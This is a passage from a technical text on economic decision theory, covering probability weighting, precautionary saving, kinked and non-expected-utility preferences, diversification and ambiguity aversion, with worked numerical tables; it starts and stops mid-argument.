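| Chance of 0, 2 and 21 | Best x without weighting | Best x with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.78, 0.02 | $68 | $46 |
| 0.11, 0.47, 0.42 | $73 | $38 |

The second row is a likelihood-ratio improvement on the first. At these positions, a return of 21 makes the investor so rich that extra money in that state hardly matters to her. What matters is the moderate gain relative to the loss. The true probability of the loss falls by 45% and that of the moderate gain by 40%, so someone who does not weight probabilities buys more. With weighting, the loss loses only 29% of its weight, because the steep part of ω still applies in full, while the moderate gain loses 40%. (Rounding the corner of ω slightly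 makes it differentiable and barely changes the amounts.)

In this example, the weighting destroys the order between the two distributions. *Preservation of some stochastic orders by distortion functions* (2024) shows that the distortion p⁵ can also undo a different order, which compares how much longer components are expected to last after surviving for some time.

For investors with a concave u\*, it is enough that G(s;θ̂)/G(s;θ) rises with s, which is a weaker condition. Auction theorists call this the reverse hazard rate order, and *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) places it between the likelihood-ratio order and first-order dominance. The new return then has the same distribution as the higher of the old return and an independent random floor whose cumulative distribution is this ratio. If the floor is below r, it reduces some losses and lowers marginal utility in those states,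 so at the old best x an extra dollar in the asset is worth at least as much as before. If the floor is at or above r, the asset never does worse than the safe one. In either case, a risk-averse expected-utility investor has no reason to buy less.

Weighting preserves this order if the elasticity pω1(p)/ω(p), the percentage change in ω for a 1% change in p, never rises with p. The proportional rate at which ω(G(s;θ)) grows with s equals this elasticity at p = G(s;θ) times g(s;θ)/G(s;θ). Better odds raise g/G by assumption, and they lower G, which raises the elasticity or leaves it unchanged, so the growth rate rises. The function with two slopes fails the condition because its elasticity drops from 1 to 0.47 at p = 0.1 and then rises to 0.9. The function p + κp(1 − p) satisfies it for every κ between 0 and 1, so a risk-averse investor who weights probabilities this way buys more after any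 likelihood-ratio improvement.

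## Saving against future risk

A worker whose income next year has become less certain may respond by saving more this year. Economists call this precautionary saving. In the simplest model, a person has an amount w to spend over two periods and earns no interest. She saves y, spends w − y now and will spend y + ε later, where ε is a random gain or loss with a mean of zero. She chooses y to maximise

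V(w − y for sure) + V(Fy),

where Fy is the distribution of y + ε. Her precautionary motive is positive if adding the risk raises the best y.

Under expected utility, the best y satisfies

u\*1(w − y) = E[u\*1(y + ε)].

If u\*1 is convex, so that u\*111 ≥ 0, a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. The risk then increases the right-hand side and makes an extra dollar of saving worth more. With log utility, w = 10 and an even chance of gaining or losing 2, saving rises from 5 to 5.37. With quadratic utility, u\*1 is a straight line, so saving stays at 5.

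Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990) showed that theorems about risk aversion become theorems about precautionary saving when −u\*1 replaces u\*. The Arrow–Pratt ratio then becomes −u\*111/u\*11, which Kimball called absolute prudence. The precautionary premium is the sure addition to later income that would cancel the effect of the risk on saving. For a small risk, it is approximately half the variance times absolute prudence. In the log example, the exact premium is 0.70.

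### Downside risk and probability weighting

Under expected utility, u\*111 ≥ 0 also means that a person is averse to downside risk. If she must bear an extra zero-mean gamble, she would rather have it accompany a good outcome than a bad one. More generally, she prefers F to G whenever F third-order stochastically dominates G, meaning that everyone with an increasing, concave u\* and a convex u\*1 prefers F. Without independence, aversion to downside risk and a precautionary motive need not go together, so asking people about downside risk is not a reliable test for a precautionary motive.

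A lottery pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $200 with probability 0.8. A coin flip to win or lose $10 is added either whenever the lottery pays $100 or a quarter of the time it pays $200, so it happens with probability 0.2 either way. For someone with log utility who does not weight probabilities, the flip lowers the lottery's certainty equivalent by 17 cents if it is added to the $100 and by 4 cents if it is added to the $200. If she weights probabilities with ω(p) = p + 0.4p(1 − p), the reductions are 35 and 50 cents, so she prefers the flip when the lottery pays $100. The $200 outcome covers a wide range of ranks, and adding the flip to part of it moves the losses to the bottom of that range, where ω is steep, and the gains to the top, where ω is flatter. The $100 outcome covers a narrow range, over which the slope of ω changes little.

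Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2017), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis Without the Independence Axiom*, characterise the preferences that respect a given kind of stochastic dominance. For third-order dominance and a smooth V, every local utility function must be increasing and concave in z and have a convex slope. For rank-dependent utility, that slope is ω1(F(z))·u\*1(z). At a sure outcome, F jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope jumps unless ω1(0) = ω1(1). A convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain, so these two values must be equal. Since risk aversion requires that ω1 never rise, ω1 must be constant. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues conclude that rank-dependent preferences respect third-order dominance only if they are expected-utility preferences.

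Saving is much less demanding. Let ε be +e or −e with equal chance, and let q = ω(½) be the weight on the loss. If u\* is quadratic, say 20z − z²/2, marginal utility is 20 − z and the first-order condition becomes

w − y = q(y − e) + (1 − q)(y + e),

which gives

y = (w + e(2q − 1))/2.

The weighting has the same effect on saving as losing e(2q − 1) of later income, and she makes up half of that loss by spending less now. The function ω(p) = p + 0.4p(1 − p) gives q = 0.6. With w = 10 and e = 2, saving rises from 5 to 5.2, even though u\*111 = 0. The table also covers two other utility functions.

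| Marginal utility u\*1(z) | Sign of u\*111 | Saving without risk | With risk, no weighting | With risk, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 − z | Zero | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| 1/z | Positive | 5.00 | 5.37 | 5.52 |
| 100 − z² | Negative | 5.00 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

The log saver in the middle row, with q = 0.6, is the same person who preferred the coin flip on the bad outcome. She violates downside risk aversion, yet the weighting increases her saving under risk.

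### What rank-dependent savers need

Chateauneuf, Lakhnati and Langlais (2016), in *On the precautionary motive for savings and prudence in the rank-dependent utility framework*, call a person prudent if she never saves less after a mean-preserving spread in her future income, even if that income is already risky. They prove that if she has the same concave u\* in both periods and ω is smooth, she is prudent if and only if ω is concave and u\*1 is convex. The equivalence also holds when utility differs between the periods, provided that marginal utility in the first period falls from infinity to zero.

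The proof that the conditions suffice uses Kimball's substitution. The marginal value of saving is the average of u\*1 under the weighted probabilities. Its negative is the value that a rank-dependent person with utility function −u\*1 would place on the same income. Because −u\*1 is increasing and concave, and ω is concave, this person dislikes every mean-preserving spread, so each spread raises the marginal value of saving.

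When a certain income becomes risky, ω need not be concave. If u\*1 is convex, it is enough that ω(p) is never below p. The weighted mean of ε is then zero or negative. By convexity, average marginal utility under the weighted probabilities is at least marginal utility at the weighted mean income, which is at least u\*1(y). Concavity of ω is necessary only if saving must respond in the same direction to every further increase in risk.

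Chateauneuf and colleagues show that a small enough zero-mean risk never lowers saving, whatever the sign of u\*111, if ω is concave and above p everywhere between 0 and 1, and u\* is strictly concave. With q = 0.6, a risk of ±1 raises saving to 5.05 for the saver in the table's last row, a risk of ±2 leaves it at 5.00, and a risk of ±3 lowers it to 4.84. The weighting acts like a loss of income proportional to e, while the curvature of u\*1 has an effect proportional to e², so the weighting dominates as e shrinks.

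### Moving the outcome and the lottery together

An extra dollar of saving adds a dollar to every later outcome, so it changes both arguments of the local utility function u(z,F). A test for downside risk changes only z. To allow for both changes, let t̃ be any random gain or loss, let Fy now be the distribution of y + t̃, and define

M(t) = d/dy u(y + t, Fy).

M(t) is the total derivative of local utility with respect to wealth, evaluated at a gain or loss of t. Under expected utility, it equals u\*1(y + t).

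Proposition 7.4 of Raymond and Song states that a person has a positive precautionary motive if V is Hadamard differentiable and M(t) is strictly decreasing and convex in t, for every y and t̃. The proof applies Machina's exact formula for large changes to the straight path from the sure outcome y to the risky outcome y + ε:

V(y + ε) − V(y) = ∫₀¹ {E[u(y + ε, Fα)] − u(y, Fα)} dα,

where V(y + ε) is short for the value of that lottery and Fα is the mixture a fraction α of the way along. Raising y shifts the whole path. Differentiating both sides with respect to y therefore replaces each local utility with the matching value of M, and the integrand becomes E[M(ε)] − M(0). Since M is convex and ε has a mean of zero, this is never negative, so the risk raises the marginal value of saving. Because M is decreasing, the marginal value of saving also falls as y rises, and the best y must go up to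 restore the balance with present spending.

For rank-dependent utility, the slope of M is

M′(t) = ω1(F(t))·u\*11(y + t),

where F is the distribution of t̃. The ranks do not change when every outcome rises by a dollar, so ω1 is not differentiated. If u\* is quadratic, u\*11 is a negative constant. With a concave ω, ω1 falls as t rises, so M′ rises towards zero and M is convex. The saver in the table's first row therefore passes the test because of the weighting alone. Downside risk aversion would require the function ω1(F(z))·u\*1(z) to be convex in z, whereas here it is enough that ω1 falls and u\*1 is convex.

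In the portfolio problem, a test based only on how local utility varies with z accepts some investors who buy less when they become richer. For rank-dependent savers, the corresponding test instead rejects people who save more under risk.

### Comparing the strength of the motive

Raymond and Song also compare people by the strength of their precautionary motive. Following Kimball, they consider an exposure x to a risk s̃ with a positive mean and look for the x that minimizes the marginal value of saving. More exposure raises average later income, which makes saving less valuable, but it also adds risk, which makes saving more valuable to a prudent person. Someone with a stronger precautionary motive should therefore reach the minimum at a lower x.

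Proposition 7.3 states that this x rises with θ under four conditions:

- V is twice Hadamard differentiable.
- The objective, −dV/dy at the distribution of y + xs̃, is quasiconcave in x.
- M(t) is strictly decreasing in t.
- −M′(t) is log-supermodular in (t,θ).

The last condition means that −M″(t)/M′(t) falls as θ rises. Under expected utility, this ratio is Kimball's absolute prudence. Raymond and Song use it as a general measure and say that one person has a stronger motive than another if the first person's ratio is at least as high as the second's at every y, t and t̃.

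For rank-dependent utility, the ratio is

−ω11(F(t))f(t)/ω1(F(t)) − u\*111(y + t)/u\*11(y + t),

where f is the density of t̃. The curvature of the weighting function and prudence over money simply add up. It follows that a person has the stronger motive if she has both a more concave ω and a more prudent u\*, provided that u\*111 is nonnegative for both people.

Unlike the conditions for investors, this ranking depends on which V represents a person's preferences over lotteries, because the objective in Proposition 7.3 is a derivative of V. Replacing V with an increasing function g(V) changes the marginal value of saving from dV/dy to g′(V)·dV/dy. Since the exposure x affects V, it also affects g′(V), so the replacement can change which x is best.

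### The same attitude to risk with different saving

Kreps–Porteus preferences, under which later spending c contributes g(E[v(c)]) to total utility, show why the choice of V matters: g affects saving but not the ranking of lotteries. Kimball and Weil (1992), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, a working paper published in 2009, study saving under these preferences. An equivalent way to write the problem, with the same utility function T for sure spending in both periods, is to maximise

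T(w − y) + T(CE(y)),

where CE(y) is the certainty equivalent of y + ε under v. The curvature of T measures resistance to shifting spending over time, and g is concave when T is more curved than v.

Suppose three people have v(c) = ln c, so they rank all lotteries identically. They differ in ρ = −cT″/T′, their resistance to shifting spending over time. Each has w = 10 and faces the risk of ±2.

| ρ | V for later spending | g | Raymond and Song's measure at a sure c | Saving |
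|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2e^(½E[ln c]) | Convex | 3/c | 5.52 |
| 1 | E[ln c] | Linear | 2/c | 5.37 |
| 2 | −e^(−E[ln c]) | Concave | 1.5/c | 5.29 |

All three would save 5 without the risk. We could not tell them apart by their choices between lotteries over later spending, but we could by their responses to a change in the interest rate.

The marginal value of saving is T′(CE(y))·CE′(y). A risk lowers the certainty equivalent, which raises T′ if T is concave. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, extra saving also reduces the premium a person would pay to avoid the risk, so CE′(y) is at least 1. Both effects raise the marginal value of saving. Someone who shifts spending easily responds more to the second effect, so saving is highest in the top row. As ρ grows, saving approaches 5.2, where present spending and the certainty equivalent of later spending are both 4.8.

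Neither effect depends on expected utility. Both hold for any risk-averse person with a concave T whose premium for avoiding a risk does not rise with wealth. A mean–variance saver is the boundary case. If she values a lottery at its mean minus 0.1 times its variance, the risk of ±2 lowers that value by 0.4 at any level of saving. She therefore saves 5.2 for any strictly concave T.

Corollary 7.5 of Raymond and Song gives a different set of sufficient conditions for Kreps–Porteus preferences. First-period utility is concave, v is strictly concave with v‴ ≥ 0, and g is concave. These conditions make M convex, because its second derivative is

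g′(E[v])·v‴(y + t) + g″(E[v])·v″(y + t)·E[v′],

where the expectations are taken at y + t̃, and neither term is negative. Kimball and Weil list both routes to a positive motive: decreasing absolute risk aversion, or v‴ ≥ 0 with a concave g. The saver with ρ = ½ fails the corollary because her g is convex, but she qualifies by the other route.

When v is quadratic, absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, so only the shape of g can make the precautionary motive positive. Kimball and Weil show that the precautionary premium is then positive if g is concave and negative if g is convex. For example, let v(c) = 10c − c²/2 and T(c) = √c, which make g convex over the relevant range. The risk of ±2 lowers saving from 5 to 4.85, even though this person respects third-order dominance because v‴ = 0. A test based on downside risk can therefore be too lenient for Kreps–Porteus preferences, whereas it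 is too strict for rank-dependent preferences.

Expected utility also hides how much the strength of the motive depends on attitudes to time. If relative risk aversion γ and resistance ρ are both constant, its relative strength for small risks is γ(1 + 1/ρ). This is 2.11 when γ = 2 and ρ = 18, and 27 when γ = 18 and ρ = 2. Expected utility requires γ and ρ to be equal, and a compromise value of 6 for both gives a relative strength of 7.

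Greater risk aversion strengthens the precautionary saving motive in this family for risks of any size if ρ is at least 1 or at least γ. When ρ is below both, Kimball and Weil construct two-outcome risks for which a small rise in γ reduces the precautionary premium. They consider these cases empirically unlikely because they see strong evidence that ρ is at least 1.

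## Kinked preferences and preferences against diversification

Most of the results on investment and saving assume that V is Hadamard differentiable, and the main results on investment also assume that U has a single peak in the amount invested. Differentiability is harder to satisfy under probability weighting, which puts kinks in how V responds to payoffs. The single-peak assumption can fail even for people who dislike every increase in risk.

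### Two kinds of payoff kink

Some kinks have nothing to do with attitudes to risk. For example, if income above $100 is taxed at 50%, an extra dollar before tax is worth less above $100 than below it. Machina calls such a kink locally separable because the effects of changing several payoffs at once still add up, which they do not at a locally nonseparable kink.

Suppose two equally likely states both pay $100. One person maximises expected income after the tax. The other pays no tax and has u\*(z) = z and the weighting function ω(p) = p + 0.4p(1 − p), which gives the worse of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.6. The table shows how V changes with the payoffs.

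| Change in payoffs | With the tax | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One state pays $1 more | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Both states pay $1 more | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| One state pays $1 less | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Both states pay $1 less | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With the tax, changing both states has twice the effect of changing one. With weighting, it has more than twice the effect for a gain and less than twice for a loss, because a gain in one state alone makes that state the better one, with a weight of 0.4, and a loss makes it the worse one, with a weight of 0.6.

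Machina proves that expected utility and Fréchet differentiable preferences can have only separable kinks, while rank-dependent preferences with a smooth, nonlinear ω have nonseparable kinks at every lottery. This is true even of a lottery whose outcomes all differ, where a small change in any one payoff leaves the ranks unchanged. We can always divide the probability of one outcome into parts and vary their payoffs separately, as the table does with two states that both start at $100. Since ω is not linear, this reveals a kink at one or more of the outcomes.

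These preferences can still be Hadamard differentiable. That property concerns only paths along which every cumulative probability changes smoothly, and changing the payoff of an outcome that has positive probability makes some cumulative probabilities jump. Machina concludes that results derived from local utility functions usually extend to rank-dependent preferences, unless those results involve derivatives with respect to payoffs.

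For an investor, the kink matters only at x = 0, where every state pays the same and moving from a small short position to a small long one reverses the ranks of the states. While x is positive, changing it changes the payoff in each state but not the ranks, so U is smooth.

The argument from slopes to best actions still holds when U has a kink at one value of x, provided U is continuous in x and has a single peak, because we can compare two actions by integrating the slope of U on either side of the kink. This also helps with disappointment aversion, where kinks occur at lotteries that put positive probability on their own certainty equivalent. If returns have a density, the investor holds such a lottery only at x = 0.

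### Investors who stay out at every level of wealth

The kink does affect what the investor chooses. It explains why the log investor with ω(p) = p + κp(1 − p), a safe return of 1 and an asset that pays 0.5 or 2 with equal chance holds none of the asset once κ reaches 2/3. Just above x = 0, the slope of U is

(1/w)·[(½ − κ/4)·1 − (½ + κ/4)·½] = (1/w)·(¼ − 3κ/8).

Just below x = 0, where the return of 2 is the bad outcome, the slope of U is (1/w)·(¼ + 3κ/8). If κ is at least 2/3, U rises until x = 0 and does not rise beyond it. Wealth scales both slopes but does not change their signs. The best investment is therefore zero at every level of wealth, so the theorem that investment rises with wealth holds only in the sense that investment never falls.

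With κ = 0.8, the weight on the worse outcome is 0.7. The investor buys the asset only if the safe return is below 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, and sells it short only if the safe return is above 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55. Between these values she neither buys nor shorts the asset. An expected-utility investor with a differentiable u\* would stay out only if the safe return were exactly equal to the asset's true mean return, 1.25.

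The economists Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak named this behaviour in 1990. As Machina reports their definitions, a person is first-order risk averse at a wealth level if the premium for avoiding t times a zero-mean risk shrinks in proportion to t as t goes to zero, and second-order risk averse if it shrinks in proportion to t². The table gives the premiums that two people with log utility and $100 would pay to avoid a coin flip.

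| Coin flip | Without weighting | With κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose $10 | 50 cents | $2.48 |
| Win or lose $1 | 0.5 cents | 20.5 cents |
| Win or lose 10 cents | 0.005 cents | 2.0 cents |

The person with κ = 0.4 turns down every 50-50 bet whose possible gain is less than 1.5 times the possible loss, however small the stakes. A kink in u\* also produces first-order risk aversion, but only at the wealth level of the kink. Machina cites a later proof by Zvi Safra and Segal that expected-utility and Fréchet differentiable preferences are second-order risk averse at almost every wealth level.

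Insurance offers some evidence about which description fits better. People at many levels of wealth often buy full cover at more than the fair price. With κ = 0.4, a person facing a 1% chance of a loss gives it a weight of 0.01396, and so buys full cover at any price up to about 40% above the fair one. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with a smooth u\* would leave part of the loss uninsured at any price above the fair one. If u\* has one kink, full cover is best only if wealth after paying for it is at the kink. Edi Karni and others have therefore argued for rank-dependent utility in this setting.

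Machina is not convinced, because different beliefs could explain the same purchases. If the true chance of an art theft is 0.5% and the insurer charges 20% more than the fair price, any risk-averse owner who puts the chance at 0.6% or higher buys full cover. Different beliefs can also explain why other people refuse subsidised insurance, which no risk-averse person with correct beliefs would do under any of the three models he compares. He adds that rank-dependent utility makes an odd prediction when a policy excludes some event, such as war. If the payoff in that event is fixed, the cover a person buys can rise and then fall as wealth in the other states grows, because the ranking of the states changes.

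### An improved asset with a smaller share

Nonseparable kinks cause more trouble when both assets are risky, since the investor may then hold some of each and still be at a kink. Ghili and Klibanoff (2018), in *Ellsberg behavior*, study a requirement they call Monotonicity in Mixtures. If shifting weight from option g to option f is desirable, it must remain desirable after f improves in some states and worsens in none. They show that convex preferences with kinks violate this requirement, and that rank-dependent investors with a concave u\* and a concave ω must therefore sometimes reduce an asset's share when its returns improve in the sense of first-order dominance. (Most of their paper concerns people who do not know the probabilities.)

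In this example, two states are equally likely. Fund A pays $2 per dollar invested if the first state occurs and nothing if the second does, and fund B does the reverse. Fund A's payment then rises, first to $2.50 and then to $3. The table shows fund A's share of three investors' portfolios.

| Investor | A pays $2 | A pays $2.50 | A pays $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, no weighting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
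| Log utility, κ = 0.4 | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Utility −1/z, no weighting | 50% | 47% | 45% |

In the first two columns, the investor in the middle row divides her money so that she receives the same amount in both states. When A pays more per dollar, she needs less of it to match B. Ghili and Klibanoff explain this with an analogy to consumer theory. An improvement in A makes money in the first state cheaper, which normally leads a person to buy more of it at the expense of the second state. At a kink this substitution disappears, but the investor is still richer and wants more in both states, and getting more in the second state requires more of B.

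When the only other asset is safe, the same log investor buys more of a single risky asset after any first-order improvement, as the section on changing odds explained. The two results are compatible because a portfolio of one safe and one risky asset reaches the kink only at x = 0.

The problem can also arise with smooth indifference curves, as the bottom row shows. Ghili and Klibanoff find that the requirement also limits how quickly the slope of a smooth indifference curve can change. According to the older literature they review, the limit for risk-averse expected-utility investors is log utility. If u\* is no more concave than the logarithm, an improvement never reduces the asset's share.

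### Risk aversion without a liking for diversification

Under expected utility, a person is risk averse exactly when she likes to diversify, meaning that if she finds several assets equally good, she finds every portfolio of them at least as good. Dekel (1989), in *Asset Demands Without the Independence Axiom*, shows that without expected utility, a person who likes to diversify is still risk averse, but a risk-averse person may not like to diversify.

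Dekel's counterexample has the form V(F) = g(E[v(z)]) + g(E[z]), where v is increasing and concave and g is increasing. The local utility function is g′(E[v])·v(z) + g′(E[z])·z, which is concave, so the person dislikes every mean-preserving spread. But if g is convex enough, the person prefers a very high value of either E[v(z)] or E[z] to fairly high values of both.

To see the effect on a portfolio, let g(y) = e^(0.3(y − 125)) and v(z) = z + 20 − (z − 100)²/200, and let θ multiply the second term of V. A higher θ makes the person less risk averse at every lottery. She has $100, cannot borrow, and can invest $x in the asset that pays 0.5 or 2, with r = 1. Then E[v] = 120 + x/4 − x²/320 and E[z] = 100 + x/4.

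| Amount invested | E[v] | E[z] | U at θ = 0.95 | U at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 120 | 100 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| $40 | 125 | 110 | 1.011 | 1.011 |
| $80 | 120 | 120 | 0.435 | 0.446 |
| $100 | 113.75 | 125 | 0.984 | 1.034 |

U has one peak near $40 and another at $100. At θ = 0.95 the best investment is about $40, and at θ = 1 it is the full $100. It jumps at a θ slightly below 0.98, where she is indifferent between the two amounts and likes everything in between less. James Tobin called investors who put everything into one asset "plungers", and observed in the 1950s that his derivation of mean–variance preferences from expected utility could not produce them.

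In this example the best action still rises with θ, because θ multiplies a term that always grows with x. The rank-dependent pair in the section on single peaks shows that the best action can also jump down. So a single peak is not necessary for the result, but replacing that assumption with risk aversion does not guarantee the result.

A more ordinary cause of two peaks is having to choose between two plans, such as renting a flat and buying a house, before learning how the investment turns out. V is then the higher of two functions, one for each plan. A small investment may suit one plan and a large investment the other, so U can have two peaks even if it has only one under each plan. Machina points out that the kinks where the two functions cross bend the opposite way from those caused by risk-averse probability weighting. As a result, the best investment never lies at such a crossing,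 whereas under such weighting it can stay at a kink over a wide range of prices.

### Which preferences guarantee a single peak

Dekel shows that a preference for diversification follows if V is risk averse and quasiconcave in F. Quasiconcavity implies that a random choice between two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. The proof compares a portfolio split equally between two equally good assets with a coin flip that decides which asset the person gets. The coin flip has the same mean but more spread, so a risk-averse person likes the portfolio at least as much. By quasiconcavity, she likes the coin flip at least as much as either asset.

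Betweenness preferences always satisfy the second requirement, because they make the coin flip as good as either lottery. Risk-averse people with weighted utility therefore have a single peak in the portfolio problem. Rank-dependent preferences with a concave ω generally fail the requirement. With ω(p) = 2p − p² and u\*(z) = z, a sure $25 and an even chance of nothing or $100 are both worth $25, but a coin flip between them is worth only $18.75. Yet a portfolio with half of each, which pays $12.50 or $62.50, is still worth $25. Dekel's condition is sufficient but not necessary. He constructs smooth preferences that violate it but still favour diversification because the person is risk averse enough.

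He, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, distinguish preferences for diversification by how the two payoffs being mixed move together. The table lists the attitude to risk a person must have if she likes to mix every pair of a given kind whose two payoffs she finds equally good.

| Pairs she likes to mix | What follows about risk |
|---|---|
| Payoffs that rise and fall together | Nothing |
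| Payoffs with the same distribution that move in opposite directions | She likes the mean for sure at least as much as the lottery |
| Independent payoffs with the same distribution | The same, if preferences satisfy a stronger continuity condition |
| Payoffs that could swap places without changing their joint distribution | She dislikes every mean-preserving spread, and the converse also holds |

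The idea behind the second row is to pair a lottery with its mirror image, which pays most when the original pays least. The average of the two has the same mean and a smaller range, and repeating the step shrinks the range towards the mean.

The top row describes the portfolio problem. Final wealth rises with the asset's return whether the investor puts in $40 or $100, and investing $70 gives an equal mixture of the two. Having a single peak therefore means liking mixtures of pairs that rise and fall together. He and colleagues show that a person can like such mixtures and still like every spread. Dekel's investor is risk averse but does not like these mixtures. Under expected utility, liking them is equivalent to risk aversion, so the textbook treatment needs no separate assumption.

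### Methods that need no derivatives

When V is kinked, some predictions follow directly from the ranking of options. Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha took this approach in 1986 for a firm that can sell its output in advance on a futures market. Let the firm produce q at cost c(q), sell an amount h at the futures price f, and sell the rest at an uncertain price p. Writing k = q − h for the amount left exposed, profit is

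fq − c(q) + k(p − f).

For any k, the best output q maximises the sure part of profit, fq − c(q), since a larger sure part raises profit in every state. The firm therefore produces until marginal cost equals f, and output rises with f if marginal cost is increasing. This requires only that the firm prefers first-order dominant distributions of profit, so its attitude to risk affects k but not q.

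*Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) derives a more general result for regular preferences over actions whose payoffs depend on the state. Preferences are regular if they are complete and transitive, the person prefers an action that pays more in every state, and, whenever she likes a at least as much as b, she also likes every mixture of the two at least as much as b. A mixture averages the payoffs state by state, so the last property means that she likes to diversify. Regular preferences can have kinks and need not involve probabilities.

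Let b be the higher action, which pays less than a in low states and more in high ones. Suppose that the payoffs change, so that a becomes â and b becomes b̂. Whitmeyer calls the actions "commonly steeper" if two conditions hold:

1. The old b pays more in every state than some mixture of a and b̂, or b has not changed.
2. The new â pays more in every state than some mixture of a and b̂, or a has not changed.

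If every pair of actions on the menu becomes commonly steeper, the best action falls or stays the same for everyone with regular preferences. The following contracts meet both conditions.

| Contract | Bad year | Good year |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, before (a) | 90 | 110 |
| Bold, before (b) | 60 | 160 |
| Cautious, after (â) | 82 | 125 |
| Bold, after (b̂) | 40 | 180 |

Suppose a person prefers a to b. If she liked b̂ at least as much as a, she would also like a mixture of 30% a and 70% b̂ at least as much as a. That mixture pays 55 or 159, which is less than b pays in both years, so she would prefer b to a, contradicting the assumption. She therefore prefers a to b̂, so she likes a mixture of 80% a and 20% b̂, which pays 80 or 124, at least as much as b̂. Since â pays more than this mixture in both years, she prefers â to b̂ and stays with the cautious contract.

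The proof uses no derivatives or local utility functions. It covers changes that make the payoffs of both actions more sensitive to the state. It assumes a preference for diversification instead of a single peak, so it applies to a rank-dependent investor with a concave u\* and a concave ω but not to Dekel's investor.

Ludovic Renou and Karl Schlag's *Ordients* (2014) also works with the preference relation instead of a utility function, but keeps a version of the first-order approach. Renou and Schlag define the ordient, a counterpart of the gradient, directly from preferences. It resembles the weak form of local utility that Chew, Epstein and Zilcha use, which has to identify the direction of an improvement but not its rate.

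Whitmeyer's result does not apply to changes in wealth. If both contracts pay $10 more in every year, the new bold contract and the cautious contract both pay more than the old bold contract in a bad year. Every mixture of the two therefore does too, and the first condition fails. A better proof could not extend the result to wealth, because regular preferences include both the log investor, who takes more risk when richer, and the quadratic investor, who takes less. For the same reason, Whitmeyer finds that a change in the price of insurance and in the size of the loss raises cover for every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, whatever her beliefs, only if the price does not rise and the loss does not shrink. Predicting the effect of wealth requires a restriction on how risk aversion changes with wealth, such as D-DARA.

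## Choice when the probabilities are unknown

Most results so far assume that a person knows the odds of each state or holds a single belief about them. But people often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) gives the example of someone who prefers a one-half chance of a prize to a chance that is equally likely to be one-quarter or three-quarters. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent, because the second chance also averages one-half. Economists call uncertainty about the odds ambiguity, and the dislike of it ambiguity aversion.

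Let v(s,x) = u\*(φ(s,x)) be the utility of action x in state s, and let E_G[v(s,x)] be its expected value when the state has distribution G. Four models of ambiguity aversion are in common use.

| Model | Value of action x |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | The minimum of E_G[v(s,x)] over all G in a set Λ |
| Variational | The minimum of E_G[v(s,x)] + c(G) over all G |
| Multiplier | The minimum of E_G[v(s,x)] + μR(G‖G\*) over all G |
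| Smooth ambiguity | ∫ ψ(E_λ[v(s,x)]) π(λ) dλ |

In the maxmin model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a person judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the distributions she considers possible. In the variational model, she considers every distribution G, adds a penalty c(G) to the action's expected utility under G, and judges the action by the lowest total. A higher penalty makes a distribution less likely to give the lowest total. Multiplier preferences are the special case c(G) = μR(G‖G\*), where G\* is her best guess and a low μ means she has little trust in it. The relative entropy R(G‖G\*) = E_G[ln(g/g\*)] measures how far G is from G\*, where g and g\* are their densities. In the smooth model, she assigns weights π(λ) to the possible distributions, which λ indexes, and uses them to average a concave function ψ of the action's expected utility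 under each.

For example, suppose an investor with log utility divides her wealth between a safe asset that pays 1 per dollar and a risky asset that pays 0.5 or 2. If the probability of the good return is q, an expected-utility investor puts a share 3q − 1 of her wealth into the risky asset, or nothing if this is negative and she cannot sell short. A maxmin investor who thinks q lies between 0.4 and 0.6 acts as if it were 0.4 and invests 20%.

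### Ordering sets of distributions

When beliefs consist of a set of distributions, we need to define what it means for them to improve. In *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, a 2021 working paper published in 2024, Dziewulski and Quah find that this requires two different orders, one for utility and one for actions.

The order for utility is weaker and requires only that every distribution in the new set Λ(θ̂) dominate some distribution in the old set Λ(θ). This ensures that a maxmin person whose utility rises with the state becomes better off, but her best action may fall even if v is supermodular. *Supplement to “Comparative Statics with Linear Objectives”* (Dziewulski and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a low action yields 5, 5 and 21 in the three states, and a high action yields 0, 8 and 24. At the lower θ, the person considers distributions A and B and all their mixtures.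 At the higher θ, she considers only C, which dominates A.

| Distribution | Probabilities of the three states | Low action | High action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 1/4, 5/8, 1/8 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 13 | 12 |

At the lower θ, the worst expected payoff is 7 for the low action and 8 for the high action, so she takes the high action. At the higher θ, these payoffs are 13 and 12, so she switches to the low action. Both actions have become more valuable, but the low action has gained more because B no longer lowers its worst expected payoff.

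The order for actions rules this out. For any G in the old set and any Ĝ in the new set, the old set must contain some K, and the new set some K̂, such that Ĝ dominates K, K̂ dominates G, and G + Ĝ = K + K̂. The example fails this condition because no distribution in the new set dominates B.

For convex and compact sets, Dziewulski and Quah prove that this order makes U supermodular whenever v is supermodular. To see why, let x̂ > x, let G be the worst distribution for x at θ, and let Ĝ be the worst for x̂ at θ̂. Replacing Ĝ by K for the action x̂, and G by K̂ for the action x, changes the sum of the two expected utilities by

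E_K[v(s,x̂) − v(s,x)] − E_Ĝ[v(s,x̂) − v(s,x)].

This is at most zero, because Ĝ dominates K and the gain from the higher action rises with s. After the replacement, the sum is still at least U(x̂,θ) + U(x,θ̂), because no distribution in a set can give less than the worst one. Therefore

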